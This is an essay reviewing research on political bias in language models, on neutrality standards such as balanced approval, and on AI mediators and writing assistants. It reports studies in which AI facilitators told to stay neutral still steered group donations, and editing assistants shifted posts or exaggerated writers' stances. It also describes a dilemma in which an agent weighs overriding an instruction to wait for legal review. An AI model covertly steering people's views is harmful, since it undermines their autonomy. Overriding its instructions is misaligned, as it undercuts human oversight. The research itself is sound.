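Source texts shape a model's worldview before anyone has judged its answers. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, give the example of YandexGPT, a Russian model that supports only Russian and English. Russian texts probably make up a larger share of its training data than of the data for a model that supports many languages. This could give it a more Russian outlook even if nobody at Yandex wanted that.

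Annotators can add their own leanings to a model. *Personality testing of large language models* describes an early study in which Santurkar and colleagues found that models' opinions leaned towards those of liberal, educated and wealthy Americans, especially when the models were trained on human feedback. Companies chose to hire the annotators, but not necessarily for their politics. The rule that training uses to combine annotators' choices also affects the model's opinions.

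Written principles are the most deliberate way to shape a model's worldview, because somebody decides how the model should behave and writes it down. Product decisions are also deliberate, but often made for commercial reasons. A company that wants to sell a chatbot in China will choose texts, annotators and filters to suit that market, and these choices affect the chatbot's politics even if nobody at the company cares about politics. When there is a legal requirement, a government makes the choice and the company works out how to comply.

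These differences affect how easily a company can remove a leaning, because it can quickly rewrite a principle but can't change what people have published in Russian.

### How models describe politicians

Buyl and colleagues wanted to compare models' outlooks without asking for their opinions. In November and December 2024, they had 19 models describe 3,991 politically relevant people, such as Edward Snowden, in whichever of the six official UN languages each model supported. In a new conversation, each model then rated how positively its own description portrayed the person, on a five-point scale. The researchers used GPT-4 to label each person with political themes, such as support for the European Union or opposition to it, so that they could compare average ratings across 61 themes.

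Models favoured different people depending on the language of the request. In English, French and Spanish, they were relatively favourable to people associated with human rights, equality and environmentalism. They were more favourable to supporters of the Chinese state when asked in Chinese, and to critics of the West when asked in Russian.

The models' origins also made a difference. Buyl and colleagues compared Chinese models answering in Chinese with American models answering in English. The American models were much more positive about Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models were more positive about Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

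Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was the American model most favourable to people with progressive values, while xAI's Grok was more favourable to people associated with national sovereignty and central authority. The models from Anthropic and OpenAI resembled Grok, and Meta's resembled Gemini. In China, Alibaba's model was more favourable to the United States and Europe than Baidu's was. Buyl and colleagues suggest this is because Baidu seems to be aiming at Chinese customers and Alibaba at international ones.

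None of this proves that the companies intended their models to have these leanings. Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify causes, because most companies publish too little about how they build their models. A company's location affects the texts it collects, the languages it supports and the laws it must obey, so the same pattern could appear even if no engineer cared about politics. The researchers also had no separate measure of what the creators believe, so they could compare the models only with the creators' reputations. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, told Dolan (2026), in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, that the models' viewpoints match "what are commonly perceived to be" those of their creators.

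Each model rated its own description, so a higher score could mean either that the model wrote a more favorable description or that it rated the same description more generously than another model would.

At least one team of designers, though, did state its aim. A European project built Teuken, a small model, to reflect European values better than English-centred models do. Its ratings in French and Spanish were among those that leaned most towards what Buyl and colleagues call progressive pluralism. So designers can sometimes produce the leaning they want, but we can't infer from a model's leaning alone that its designers intended it.

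Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, found a similar divide by asking nine models directly about 24 political issues. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, sided with the Chinese government on all five questions about China, including Tibet and the treatment of Uyghurs, while the other models mostly took the opposite side. The questions were in English, so language can't explain the difference. It could come from the texts DeepSeek learned from, its later training or legal pressure.

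### What would a neutral answer look like?

Buyl and colleagues compare models with one another and refuse to call any of them neutral. We need a definition of neutrality to say that a model leans, and not just that it differs from other models. Average public opinion is one candidate, but it changes as people's views change, and it isn't obvious why matching it would make an answer neutral.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, define neutrality by how people on each side of an issue react to an answer. Let s₁(y) be the average approval that answer y gets from one side, and s₂(y) the average approval it gets from the other. First apply Pareto optimisation, with each side's approval as a goal. The answers that remain form the Pareto frontier, P. The neutral answer y* is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the two sides:

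y* = the y in P that minimises |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|

They call this point maximum equal approval. Suppose three answers about the voting age get these scores, from 0 to 1:

| | Supporters of votes at 16 | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Answer 2 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Answer 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Answer 3 has no gap, but both sides prefer answer 2, so answer 3 isn't on the frontier. Of the other two, answer 2 has the smaller gap, so it counts as neutral. The definition excludes an answer that treats both sides equally by disappointing them both, such as a refusal to discuss the subject.

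The formula can choose a poor answer when there are few to choose from. If the frontier held only two, one scoring 0.90 and 0.60 and the other 0.55 and 0.61, the formula would choose the second because its gap is smaller, even though one side would lose 0.35 and the other would gain only 0.01. Stray and colleagues say that several measures of imbalance are reasonable, and they found similar patterns in their data when they tried maximin and a ratio.

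The definition also gives both sides equal weight, however many people are on each side. This seems fair when opinion is evenly split, but less fair when nine people in ten agree. Stray and colleagues chose American issues on which opinion is closely divided, and note that a different formula could weight the sides by size.

### How the default responses scored

To test the definition, Stray and colleagues built PARETO, a dataset covering 20 US issues, including abortion, gun control and immigration. For each issue, they adapted Reddit posts into ten prompts, ranging from neutral questions to angry ones. Five models gave their default responses: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT 5.4, Meta's Llama Maverick, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview and a version of xAI's Grok 4.1 that doesn't reason before it answers. GPT 5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer, which had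 a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about tradeoffs and reasonable disagreement.

In total, 7,434 Americans each read four answers, one on each of four issues, without knowing which model had written them. They rated every answer on seven statements, such as "This AI response is fair", which gave 208,152 ratings. These are the average scores for "I approve of this AI response", where 0.5 means neither agreeing nor disagreeing:

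| | More conservative side | More liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT, writing for conservatives | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, writing for liberals | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Four of the five models gave default responses that leaned liberal, with GPT's leaning the most. The lean was modest. GPT's gap of 0.12 is about half a step on a five-step scale, and even people on the conservative side were on average slightly more likely to approve of its answers than to disapprove. Grok's answers had almost no overall lean, but both sides liked them less than Claude's, and they reached the frontier on only 5% of issues. Grok's near-zero average also combines leanings in both directions, since its answers did better with the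 liberal side on abortion and with the conservative side on deportation.

Conservatives approved of the balanced answers almost as much as liberals did. This is evidence against the explanation that models look liberal only because conservatives dislike AI more than liberals do.

The balanced answers came closest to maximum equal approval on 60% of the issues, while no default response did so on more than 15%. On average, each side's approval of the balanced answers was less than 10% lower than its approval of an answer that took its own side. A developer can therefore gain broader approval with little loss of approval from either side, so leaving a lean in the default response starts to look like a product decision, even if the lean arose by accident.

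Some people dislike being shown the other side. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for balanced answers than for answers written for them. One participant complained about a balanced answer on school vouchers: "There are not two sides of this coin". A balanced answer in two paragraphs can also leave out a third position. The accountant, who wants a referendum first, would find neither a case for 16 nor a case for 18 quite right.

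Approval also doesn't guarantee accuracy, because an answer might please both sides by leaving out an awkward fact. Stray and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing questions about values, such as whether to tax carbon, rather than facts, such as whether the climate is changing. They suspect that having to satisfy opponents would encourage accuracy on factual questions too, but they haven't tested this.

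### What the companies and the White House ask for

Anthropic writes in Claude's constitution, which describes how the company wants its model to behave, that Claude should by default be "rightly seen as fair and trustworthy by people across the political spectrum". Claude should avoid offering unsolicited political opinions, as most professionals who deal with the public do. It should use neutral terms and represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Businesses that build products on Claude can change these defaults within limits, so a campaign group could presumably have a partisan assistant.

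This is close to balanced approval, but it depends on first judging which questions lack consensus. If a model treats a question as settled, it may present only one view, and people who think the question is open will see that as bias.

The constitution also contains political commitments. Anthropic wants Claude to protect people's ability to reach their own conclusions, and worries that a model used by so many people could make their views more alike. Anthropic also wants Claude to consider whether elections, courts and a free press can check someone's power when judging whether that power is legitimate. Most people in a democracy would accept these commitments, but someone who thinks a religious authority or ruling party should guide public opinion would not. Anthropic concedes that its approach to ethics is "not fully neutral across different ethical and philosophical positions", and aims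 for judgements that a wide range of people can feel reasonably comfortable with.

The people who wrote the principles have attracted criticism too. In *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’*, an article for the conservative Washington Free Beacon, Sibarium (2026) looks at the ethicists who shape Claude's values. Their choices affect many users, so it is reasonable to ask who they are. But their views on whether morality is objective don't show how the model will describe a tax cut, which we can learn only by looking at what it writes.

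OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. The blogger thezvi lists the rules of the February 2025 version in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. They include assuming an objective point of view, presenting perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion, and treating no topic as off limits unless another rule forbids it. The first two are defaults that a user can override. OpenAI describes a chain of command in which its own rules come first, then developers', then users', and says that most of the guidelines leave room for customisation.

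The main values here are objectivity and the user's control. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that AI should be fair, safe and freely available, and that more people should help shape it. Control and objectivity can conflict when a user tells the model to drop the objective point of view. The user gets what they want, but other people may read the result without knowing about the instruction.

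In July 2025 the White House required US government contractors to supply "ideologically neutral" AI, as Stray and colleagues note. President Trump's order, titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", calls for truthfulness and historical accuracy, and gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma. The rule is worded as a ban on every ideology, but its title and example both concern leanings on one side. Contractors might understandably check more carefully for those leanings than for nationalism.

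Anthropic, OpenAI and the White House all appeal to something like neutrality, but they would not always accept the same answer. For example, correctly stating that a popular election rumour is false would meet a standard of objectivity, but everyone who believes the rumour could stop trusting the model.

### How a company tests its own model

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested models on 1,350 pairs of requests covering 150 topics. Each pair made the same kind of request from opposite political positions, for instance by asking for an argument for Democratic healthcare policy and then one for Republican healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers were equally detailed, engaged and well supported.

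| | Even-handed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

The test assumes that bias means helping one side more than the other. That is sensible to measure, but people rated something different in PARETO, where Gemini's default responses leaned liberal. The results may differ partly because PARETO used newer versions of every company's models except Meta's. But a model could also write equally good essays for both parties on request and still favour one when the user takes no side. That default bias is more worrying in a mediator, since nobody in the group tells it which side to argue for.

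The comparison between companies was also uneven. Anthropic tested Claude with its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Claude's prompt includes instructions to be even-handed, and Anthropic acknowledges that a system prompt can noticeably change the result.

Stray and colleagues criticise the tests run by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for covering only the American divide between liberals and conservatives, for not using human judges and for hiding their methods. The first complaint is fair. The third doesn't apply to Anthropic, which published its prompts and grading instructions. Anthropic also reported that GPT-5 agreed with Claude's verdicts on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another only 85% of the time. But models that agree can still make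 the same mistakes, especially if they were trained on similar texts.

Anthropic also trains Claude towards written character traits. One is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal, and another is to respect traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive views. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* treats this as a sign that the company is adapting to political demands in the United States. That explanation is less convincing because Anthropic says it has trained models on traits like these since early 2024, well before the White House order. Anthropic added similar instructions to Claude's system prompt in 2025, which fits the explanation better but doesn't prove it.

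### Why tests of the same models disagree

Many claims about a model's politics rest on questionnaires written for people, and the results depend heavily on the questions. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models the 75 policy questions that Swiss politicians answer for a voting guide, then asked the models to vote on real Swiss referendums. The models' questionnaire answers were left of centre, but in the referendums they agreed most with two parties of the centre and centre-right, and less with the Social Democrats and the Greens.

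Two of the models voted no on 83% to 94% of the referendums, whether the proposal was progressive or conservative. They would have looked right-wing on a test of only progressive proposals and left-wing on a test of only conservative ones. Barmettler compares the models to "cautious civil servants". A mediator that tends to reject change might favour keeping the voting age at 18 simply because it is the current law.

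The way a question is worded also matters. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tested six models on 107 issues from Sweden's 2026 election. When the request took no side, Grok wrote mostly in favour of the proposition on 50 issues and DeepSeek on 38, and no model wrote mostly against any proposition. The propositions pointed in different political directions, so the models may tend to support whatever is proposed. GPT gave mostly neutral or ambivalent answers on 77 issues. This can be consistent with its liberal lean in PARETO, because an answer can take no position and still use arguments that one side prefers.

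Even the wording around an issue can make a model appear to lean to one side. Researchers often insert one topic after another into a template such as "What is your opinion on X?" *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) compared templates with more natural requests written by an AI, using the same models, topics and user positions. The templates made the models' leanings look stronger, most clearly when the request was supposed to be neutral, because the inserted phrase itself hinted at a side. Human judges also found the templates less realistic. A model that recognises a test may answer differently than it would for an ordinary user, though Chalkidis didn't check whether this happened.

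Ordinary users also rarely ask the questions found in questionnaires. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75% of US conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, but only about 0.01% included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. People are much more likely to encounter a model's leaning in its explanation of a policy than in a statement of how it would vote.

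Tests of a model's political leaning don't even have a reliable centre. The Political Compass, a popular online quiz, places people on one axis from left to right and another from libertarian to authoritarian. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that models told to answer as a centrist gave much the same answers as they did with no instruction, yet their answers to the individual propositions put them in the libertarian left. Either the models' idea of the centre is skewed or the quiz's centre point is.

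Not every leaning is a product of these problems. Alali and colleagues reversed their questions, added arguments and changed the language, and the model's stance stayed the same throughout in 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue. Changing the language shifted stances most, usually towards the side that speaks that language. The stable stances are better evidence of a lasting outlook than a single quiz score, but the prompts often named two sides and asked which was justified, leaving a model little room to decline to choose.

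*LLMs are ideological chameleons* found that models answering questions about Brazilian politics also shifted towards the user's apparent side, whether left or right. The researchers were more confident in this shift than in the models' starting point, because the statements they used may not have been equally persuasive on both sides. An AI mediator receives opinions from people with different politics at once, and a test with one user at a time can't show which of them it would shift towards.

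## Does the model's worldview change what people say and decide?

A lean in a model's default responses affects a group only if it changes what people say or decide. Such a change counts as steering if the AI, rather than the other participants, causes it. The Habermas Machine's builders looked for a link between slanted statements and changes in participants' beliefs, and found none. Later experiments have found steering, though not always in the direction the models' politics would suggest.

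### Dividing real money

Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, asked 879 participants, a few of whom took part twice, to divide money among charities in groups of three, and donated $7,200 according to the results. In each of three rounds, a group saw three charities from a list of nine. Each member privately chose how to split the money, the group discussed the decision by text for five minutes, and each member chose again. Groups that agreed more had more influence over the real donations.

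The first study, with 204 people, compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini as facilitators. All three had the same short prompt to help the group reach an exact split. The second study, with 675 people, used only Gemini. In one round it summarised the discussion, in another it watched for problems such as hasty agreement and responded with questions, and a third round had no facilitator. The order of the rounds was random. In both facilitated rounds, Gemini was instructed to stay neutral and not to introduce ideas of its own.

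Facilitation did not measurably increase agreement. On a scale from 0 to 100, agreement rose by 28.9 points without a facilitator, 31.8 with the summariser and 26.4 with the questioner, and chance could explain these differences. Facilitation also had little room to increase agreement, because more than half of the discussions without a facilitator ended in complete agreement.

But the facilitators did seem to affect where the money went. Of every dollar a group had to divide, the Global Fund for Women received 5.5 cents less with the questioner than without a facilitator, and 3.8 cents less with the summariser.

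After reading the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suggest that the facilitators kept restating the splits people had proposed, which made unusual proposals look like serious options. In one conversation from the first study, a participant wanted to split the money 40/40/20 between two animal charities and one for orphans. Another had chosen 50/50/0 but said they could "definitely change". Gemini mentioned the 50/50/0 split in five consecutive messages and asked the members in turn whether they were comfortable with it. It also invited them to argue for giving the orphans a small share, but nobody did, and the group agreed on 50/50/0.

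This kind of steering doesn't require the model to have any opinion about charities. A liberal-leaning model would presumably favour a women's rights charity, so its politics are a poor explanation for the drop. Repeating unusual proposals can lower a charity's average share if most of those proposals are low, for example because a few people want to give it nothing.

Parisi and colleagues call the steering analysis exploratory because they chose the number of groups to detect changes in agreement, not changes in donations to particular charities. With nine charities and two facilitators, there are 18 comparisons, so about one would look significant by luck at the usual threshold. Both results for the Global Fund for Women had p-values below 0.001, so luck is an unlikely explanation. However, the researchers compared final allocations, not changes during the discussion. If the groups with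 a facilitator happened to start out less keen on that charity, this would explain part of the gap. Also, the final allocations of three people who have just agreed on a split aren't independent, and a test that treats them as independent will make the results look too certain. A new experiment would be much more convincing if the researchers named the charity and the expected direction in advance.

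Parisi and colleagues also report that participants trusted the process more in the same conditions where the facilitators steered the outcome. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because no survey question asked directly about trust. Participants did prefer having a facilitator, and many wrote that it made the discussion more inclusive. But when they rated how heard they felt after each round, the average was 4.5 out of 5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either version of the facilitator. The facilitators also didn't make participation more equal. The participants who cared most about the allocations were the least likely to prefer having no facilitator, so a designer can't count on them to object to steering.

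### When there is a right answer

Nobody can say what share the Global Fund for Women should have received, so researchers can judge a facilitator's influence more easily in a "hidden profile" task, where one option is best. Each member holds only some of the facts, and those facts point to other options, so the members have to pool what they know to find the best one.

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) gave such a task to 1,475 people in 281 groups. Five members of each group had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Some groups had no help, some saw one reminder to share information, some had a human facilitator, and some had GPT-4o as the facilitator. Neither kind of facilitator received facts about the cities.

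On average, groups with GPT-4o mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than unaided groups. Much of the gain seems to have come from quiet people. In 61% of the groups with GPT-4o, every member contributed at least one new fact, compared with 39% of the unaided groups. The model often addressed people by name, which some found encouraging and others uncomfortable.

The extra facts did not improve the decisions. The best city won in 23% of the groups with GPT-4o, 30% of those with a human facilitator and 31% of those with no help, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance. If the groups with GPT-4o had chosen by counting the good and bad facts they mentioned, 63% would have picked the best city. Members seem to have given too much weight to facts about the city that had looked best to each member at the start. But with about 70 groups in each condition, the experiment could easily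 have missed a real difference of ten percentage points in either direction.

A newer experiment did find better decisions. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), 138 groups of three tried to choose the best of three candidates for an academic job. Whenever someone sent a message, GPT-5 scored how much it would help to summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member or argue against an emerging consensus. It intervened only if one of these scored above 70 out of 100. It wrote to everyone together in some groups and to each member privately in others.

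All three members chose the right candidate in 15 of the 46 unaided groups (32.6%) and in 26 of 46 groups (56.5%) with either kind of facilitator, although GPT-5 didn't know the candidates' ratings. GPT-5 may have succeeded where GPT-4o failed because it argued against early agreement and chose when to speak, whereas GPT-4o sent a message every 90 seconds. The groups and tasks also differed, so we can't tell which difference mattered. The measure may also overstate how much the facilitators helped. A group counted as successful only if its vote was unanimous, and facilitated groups were much more likely to vote unanimously, so some of the gain may have come from winning over a last dissenter.

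A facilitator can therefore change a group's decision without knowing or preferring any answer. In the hiring task, the researchers could check that the change was an improvement. But if a facilitator made groups more likely to support votes at 16, we couldn't tell from the result alone whether it had helped them reason or just pushed them.

### Editing that changes the message

An AI that rewrites people's words can pass on its outlook more directly. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) gave nine models arguments and social media posts that people had written on 13 contested topics. They told the models to turn the arguments into posts or improve the existing posts, while keeping the user's voice and meaning.

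The researchers used software to score every text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). In the main analysis, they counted only edits that stayed on the writer's side, because few users would publish a post that contradicted their own view. Even so, the models shifted posts on most topics in a consistent direction. Google's Gemma 3, for example, made posts about feminism more favourable on average, whether the writer was for or against it.

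The researchers also asked each model to write its own statement on each topic. The models' stated opinions had a correlation of 0.41 with the shifts they introduced, so a model that favoured something tended to make posts more favourable to it. This correlation accounts for only about a sixth of the variation in the shifts. On atheism, the models' statements were favourable but their edits tended to make posts less so, and a developer who tested only stated opinions would have predicted the wrong direction.

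A further test gives better evidence that a model's outlook can cause these shifts. When the researchers added an ideological viewpoint to the instructions, the edits changed in the expected direction. As the viewpoint became more conservative, the shift in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed.

But tone may explain part of the pattern. In the tests on improving posts, Gemma shifted every topic except atheism towards "in favour", including both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. It is hard to think of a political outlook that favours both. An assistant that makes angry posts politer could produce this result, because a politer attack on a politician may look less like opposition. The scoring software put about 87% of the original posts on the correct side, but no human readers checked whether the edited posts seemed to express a different opinion.

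Rewriting can also reduce a slant. According to *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026), AI summaries of news articles were less politically slanted than the articles, but the summarisers toned down pro-Republican stances more often than anti-Republican ones. Even if every summary were more moderate than its article, someone who read only the summaries would still lose more of one side's case than the other's.

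### Do people correct the text?

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested in Britain whether a slant in the AI's text does harm when users can read it carefully and reject edits. In the main study, 1,501 people wrote paragraphs about political proposals, then received AI versions that they could edit until the text reflected their opinion. The AI worked from the person's paragraph, a list of their reasons or just a number showing how strongly they agreed.

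The writers changed the AI's text only 23% of the time, and mostly in minor ways. They preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases, often because they thought it expressed their opinion better. Other people, who didn't know that AI was involved, then rated both versions. The writers seemed clearer, more optimistic and less angry when they used AI. They also seemed 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale, and 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions.

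Most writers had said they did not want AI to make them seem more extreme. Warning a new group of writers about this beforehand did not make them edit more. Instructing the AI to preserve the writer's stance didn't reliably help either. In a follow-up study, it reduced the effect from 7.4 points to 6.2, a difference that could be chance. A better method was to generate several paragraphs and use a reward model to pick the one closest to the writer's apparent stance, which reduced the effect to 3.4 points. But writers then preferred the AI's text in 49% of cases, down from 59%, probably because it also made them seem less clear and confident. A company that trains its assistant on users' preferences would have little reason to adopt this method.

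Röttger and colleagues found that AI exaggerated people's existing views, which is different from pulling everyone towards the model's own opinion. This could still mislead a mediator. If the five people had used chatbots to write their opening paragraphs about the voting age, they might have seemed more divided to the mediator than they were. It would then have based its predictions of what each person would accept on exaggerated positions.

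The changes also affected readers. AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale than the writers' own paragraphs did. The difference was 2.9 points for the paragraphs that AI had distorted most and undetectable for those it had distorted least.

AI can also influence the writer's own opinion. beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* summarizes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote with an assistant that suggested how to complete their sentences. The researchers had deliberately biased the suggestions, and the attitudes people later expressed moved towards the assistant's position. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* lists the death penalty and voting rights for felons among the topics. Because the bias was deliberate, the experiments don't show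 how much an ordinary assistant influences opinions.

### How small edits could add up

A shift of a few points in one post matters little by itself, but other people read the post, adjust their views a little and write their own posts, which the same AI may also edit. Tsirtsis and colleagues built a mathematical model of this process.

Let x be an opinion between 0 and 1. In the simplest version of the model, the AI turns it into:

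f(x) = mx + (1 − m)v

Here v is the opinion the AI treats as neutral, meaning it leaves a post expressing v unchanged and pulls every other opinion towards v. The number m, between 0 and 1, is the weight the writer's own opinion keeps, so a lower m means heavier editing.

In each round, people form a new opinion by combining the one they started with and the edited opinions of those who influence them:

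new opinion = λ × starting opinion + (1 − λ) × average edited opinion of others

The number λ measures stubbornness. (The "average" gives more weight to people with more influence.)

Suppose 0 means keeping the voting age at 18 and 1 means lowering it to 16. The average starting opinion is 0.5, everyone has a stubbornness of 0.2, and any two people influence each other equally. The AI edits lightly, with m = 0.9, and treats 0.8 as neutral. If it edits everyone's first post once, the average expressed opinion moves from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.53.

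With equal mutual influence, the average of what people read is the same as the average of the edited posts. If a is the average opinion in one round, the average in the next is:

0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.9a + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.164 + 0.72a

The average is 0.524 after one round, 0.541 after two and 0.569 after five. It stops changing when a = 0.164 + 0.72a, which gives a = 0.164 / 0.28, or about 0.586. Without the AI, it would have stayed at 0.5, so the long-run shift is about 0.086, nearly three times the 0.03 from a single edit.

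The long-run average depends heavily on stubbornness. If λ were 0.6, the average would settle at about 0.519, and the long-run shift would be smaller than the effect of one edit. If λ were almost zero, the average would end up close to 0.8 even if the AI edited only very lightly, because almost nothing would hold people to their original views.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated the process on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, replacing the straight-line formula with curves they estimated from Gemma's edits. When the topic was abortion and 60% of users relied on the AI, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the average effect of a single edit.

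The network and the edits were real, but the researchers chose the users' starting opinions and stubbornness. Simulated users who used the AI did so for every post. Real users have several assistants to choose from, write some posts themselves and get information from elsewhere, all of which could weaken the effect. But simulated users change their minds only by reading others' posts, while the autocomplete experiments suggest that writing with AI can change the writer's mind directly.

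The straight-line formula also doesn't fit what Röttger and colleagues found. If the AI pulls every opinion towards the same neutral point, people's expressed opinions should move closer together, but in that study AI made writers seem more extreme. An AI that exaggerated both sides equally could leave the average opinion unchanged and still make a compromise harder to reach. The worked example shows how a consistent lean can build up, but it isn't a forecast for any real platform.

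### One instruction on X

Tsirtsis and colleagues also examined a feature already in use on X, the "Explain this post" button, which users click to get background from Grok on another user's post. X had published the instructions it gives Grok, so the researchers could reproduce the feature and change the instructions one line at a time.

The researchers chose 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing abortion. Grok explained each post five times, making three claims each time, for a total of 1,170. Another model, GPT-5.4, then judged which side each claim supported.

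When a post supported abortion rights, 35% of Grok's claims agreed with the post's stance and 10% opposed it. When a post opposed abortion, more than half of the claims agreed with its stance and 4% opposed it. After allowing for repeated explanations of the same posts, the researchers estimated that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to back an anti-abortion post than one supporting abortion rights, with a plausible range of 9 to 38 points.

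They then removed each of X's four guidelines in turn. Only one clearly affected this gap: "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary, but remain objective." ("Based" is internet slang for being unafraid to hold unpopular views.) Including it widened the gap by about 20 points, and without it the researchers could no longer detect a bias towards either side. Grok may have treated support for abortion rights as the mainstream narrative to challenge.

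This is stronger causal evidence than the charity transcripts, because the bias disappeared when the researchers changed the instruction. It also shows that a model's default responses may reveal little about a finished product. When Americans rated a different version of Grok 4.1 for the PARETO dataset, its default answers on abortion scored better with the liberal side. The tasks also differed, but one sentence from the company running the feature may outweigh a model's usual lean.

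The audit covered one topic and posts from 2016, and it didn't measure whether Grok's explanations changed anyone's mind. It also doesn't show that X wanted to help opponents of abortion. Somebody wrote a guideline telling Grok to challenge mainstream narratives, but the guideline doesn't mention abortion, and its author may not have foreseen the effect.

The other experiments offer even less evidence of intent. The researchers told the charity facilitators in the second study to stay neutral and the editing models to preserve the user's meaning. Those instructions don't show what the models' developers wanted, but the editing shifts were broadly similar in models from different companies. Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest this may be because the models learned from much the same internet text, which would produce a common lean without any company planning it.

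## Is an AI that weighs everyone's values aligned to any values in particular?

Imagine that a developer removed every slant researchers have found in language models. The mediator's drafts would favour no side, and it would predict perfectly which of them each of the five people would accept. Such a system might seem to have no values of its own and simply to pass on the group's. There is a fairly simple argument against this:

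1. When people disagree, a system that gives one answer needs a rule for getting from their views to that answer.
2. Every such rule favours some ideal of fairness, such as equal weight for each person, more weight for stronger feelings, or protection for whoever does worst.
3. Reasonable people disagree about these ideals.
4. So a system that weighs everyone's values is aligned to contested values of its own, which are values about procedure.

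The argument is fairly convincing for a mediator with an explicit counting rule, but that doesn't settle whether it also shows that the designers' outlook wins.

### Does the system need a rule?

A system that offers several statements instead of one still needs a rule for choosing them, and a system that offers none leaves the voting age at 18. The argument doesn't apply where people agree. All five prefer draft B, the vague statement about giving young people more say, to its clumsier copy, so any sensible rule ranks B above the copy.

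Another objection is that some AI systems may not follow a stable rule. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) gave nine leading models three dilemmas in which either choice was defensible. In one, an AI agent monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak. It has been told to wait for a legal review, but the evidence suggests that waiting will cause a harmful spill. The researchers reworded each dilemma in five ways without changing anything morally relevant, and raised the stakes in five steps. Rewording alone changed how often a model took a given action by up to 99 percentage points, and no model behaved coherently across all three dilemmas. The researchers suggest that such agents aren't yet the kind of thing that can be aligned.

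Those agents had to make an immediate yes-or-no choice, which is quite unlike drafting a statement. But the experiment exposes a gap in the argument. Every system has some method of turning people's views into an answer, but a method whose answers depend on accidents of wording doesn't express an ideal of fairness. The argument therefore works best against a system like the Habermas Machine, which counts rankings by a published method. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik point out in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that alignment methods often combine people's views only implicitly. If someone asks a chatbot to find the common ground, nobody may be able to say which ideal it followed, or whether it would follow the same one next time.

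### Does every rule favour an ideal?

A majority vote gives each person equal weight, and adding up scores gives more weight to people with stronger feelings. Both pick draft A, which lowers the age to 16. Maximin, which protects whoever does worst, picks draft B.

Drawing a name from a hat and adopting that person's favourite draft expresses an ideal too, even if it looks like a way to avoid choosing one, because it gives everyone an equal chance of getting their way. The abstract of the talk *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* defends some use of chance in algorithmic decisions, but not equal chances for everyone. It draws on John Broome's theory that fairness means respecting people's claims in proportion to their strength. If 16-year-olds have a stronger claim to influence the voting age than a retired teacher does, giving them equal weight would be unfair to the 16-year-olds.

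Every deliberate rule for combining values favours some ideal, but people can use the same rule without sharing that ideal. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, lists several reasons for voting: it may lead to better decisions, it lets more people live under rules they have endorsed, and it treats people as equals. Someone else might accept a vote only because it ends the discussion.

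### Who counts, and how does anyone find out what they think?

The counting rule is only one of the choices that designers have to make. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, discusses proposals to have an AI follow society's combined ethical views, and identifies three decisions that each of them requires:

- standing, or whose views count
- measurement, or how the system finds out what those views are
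- aggregation, or how it combines them

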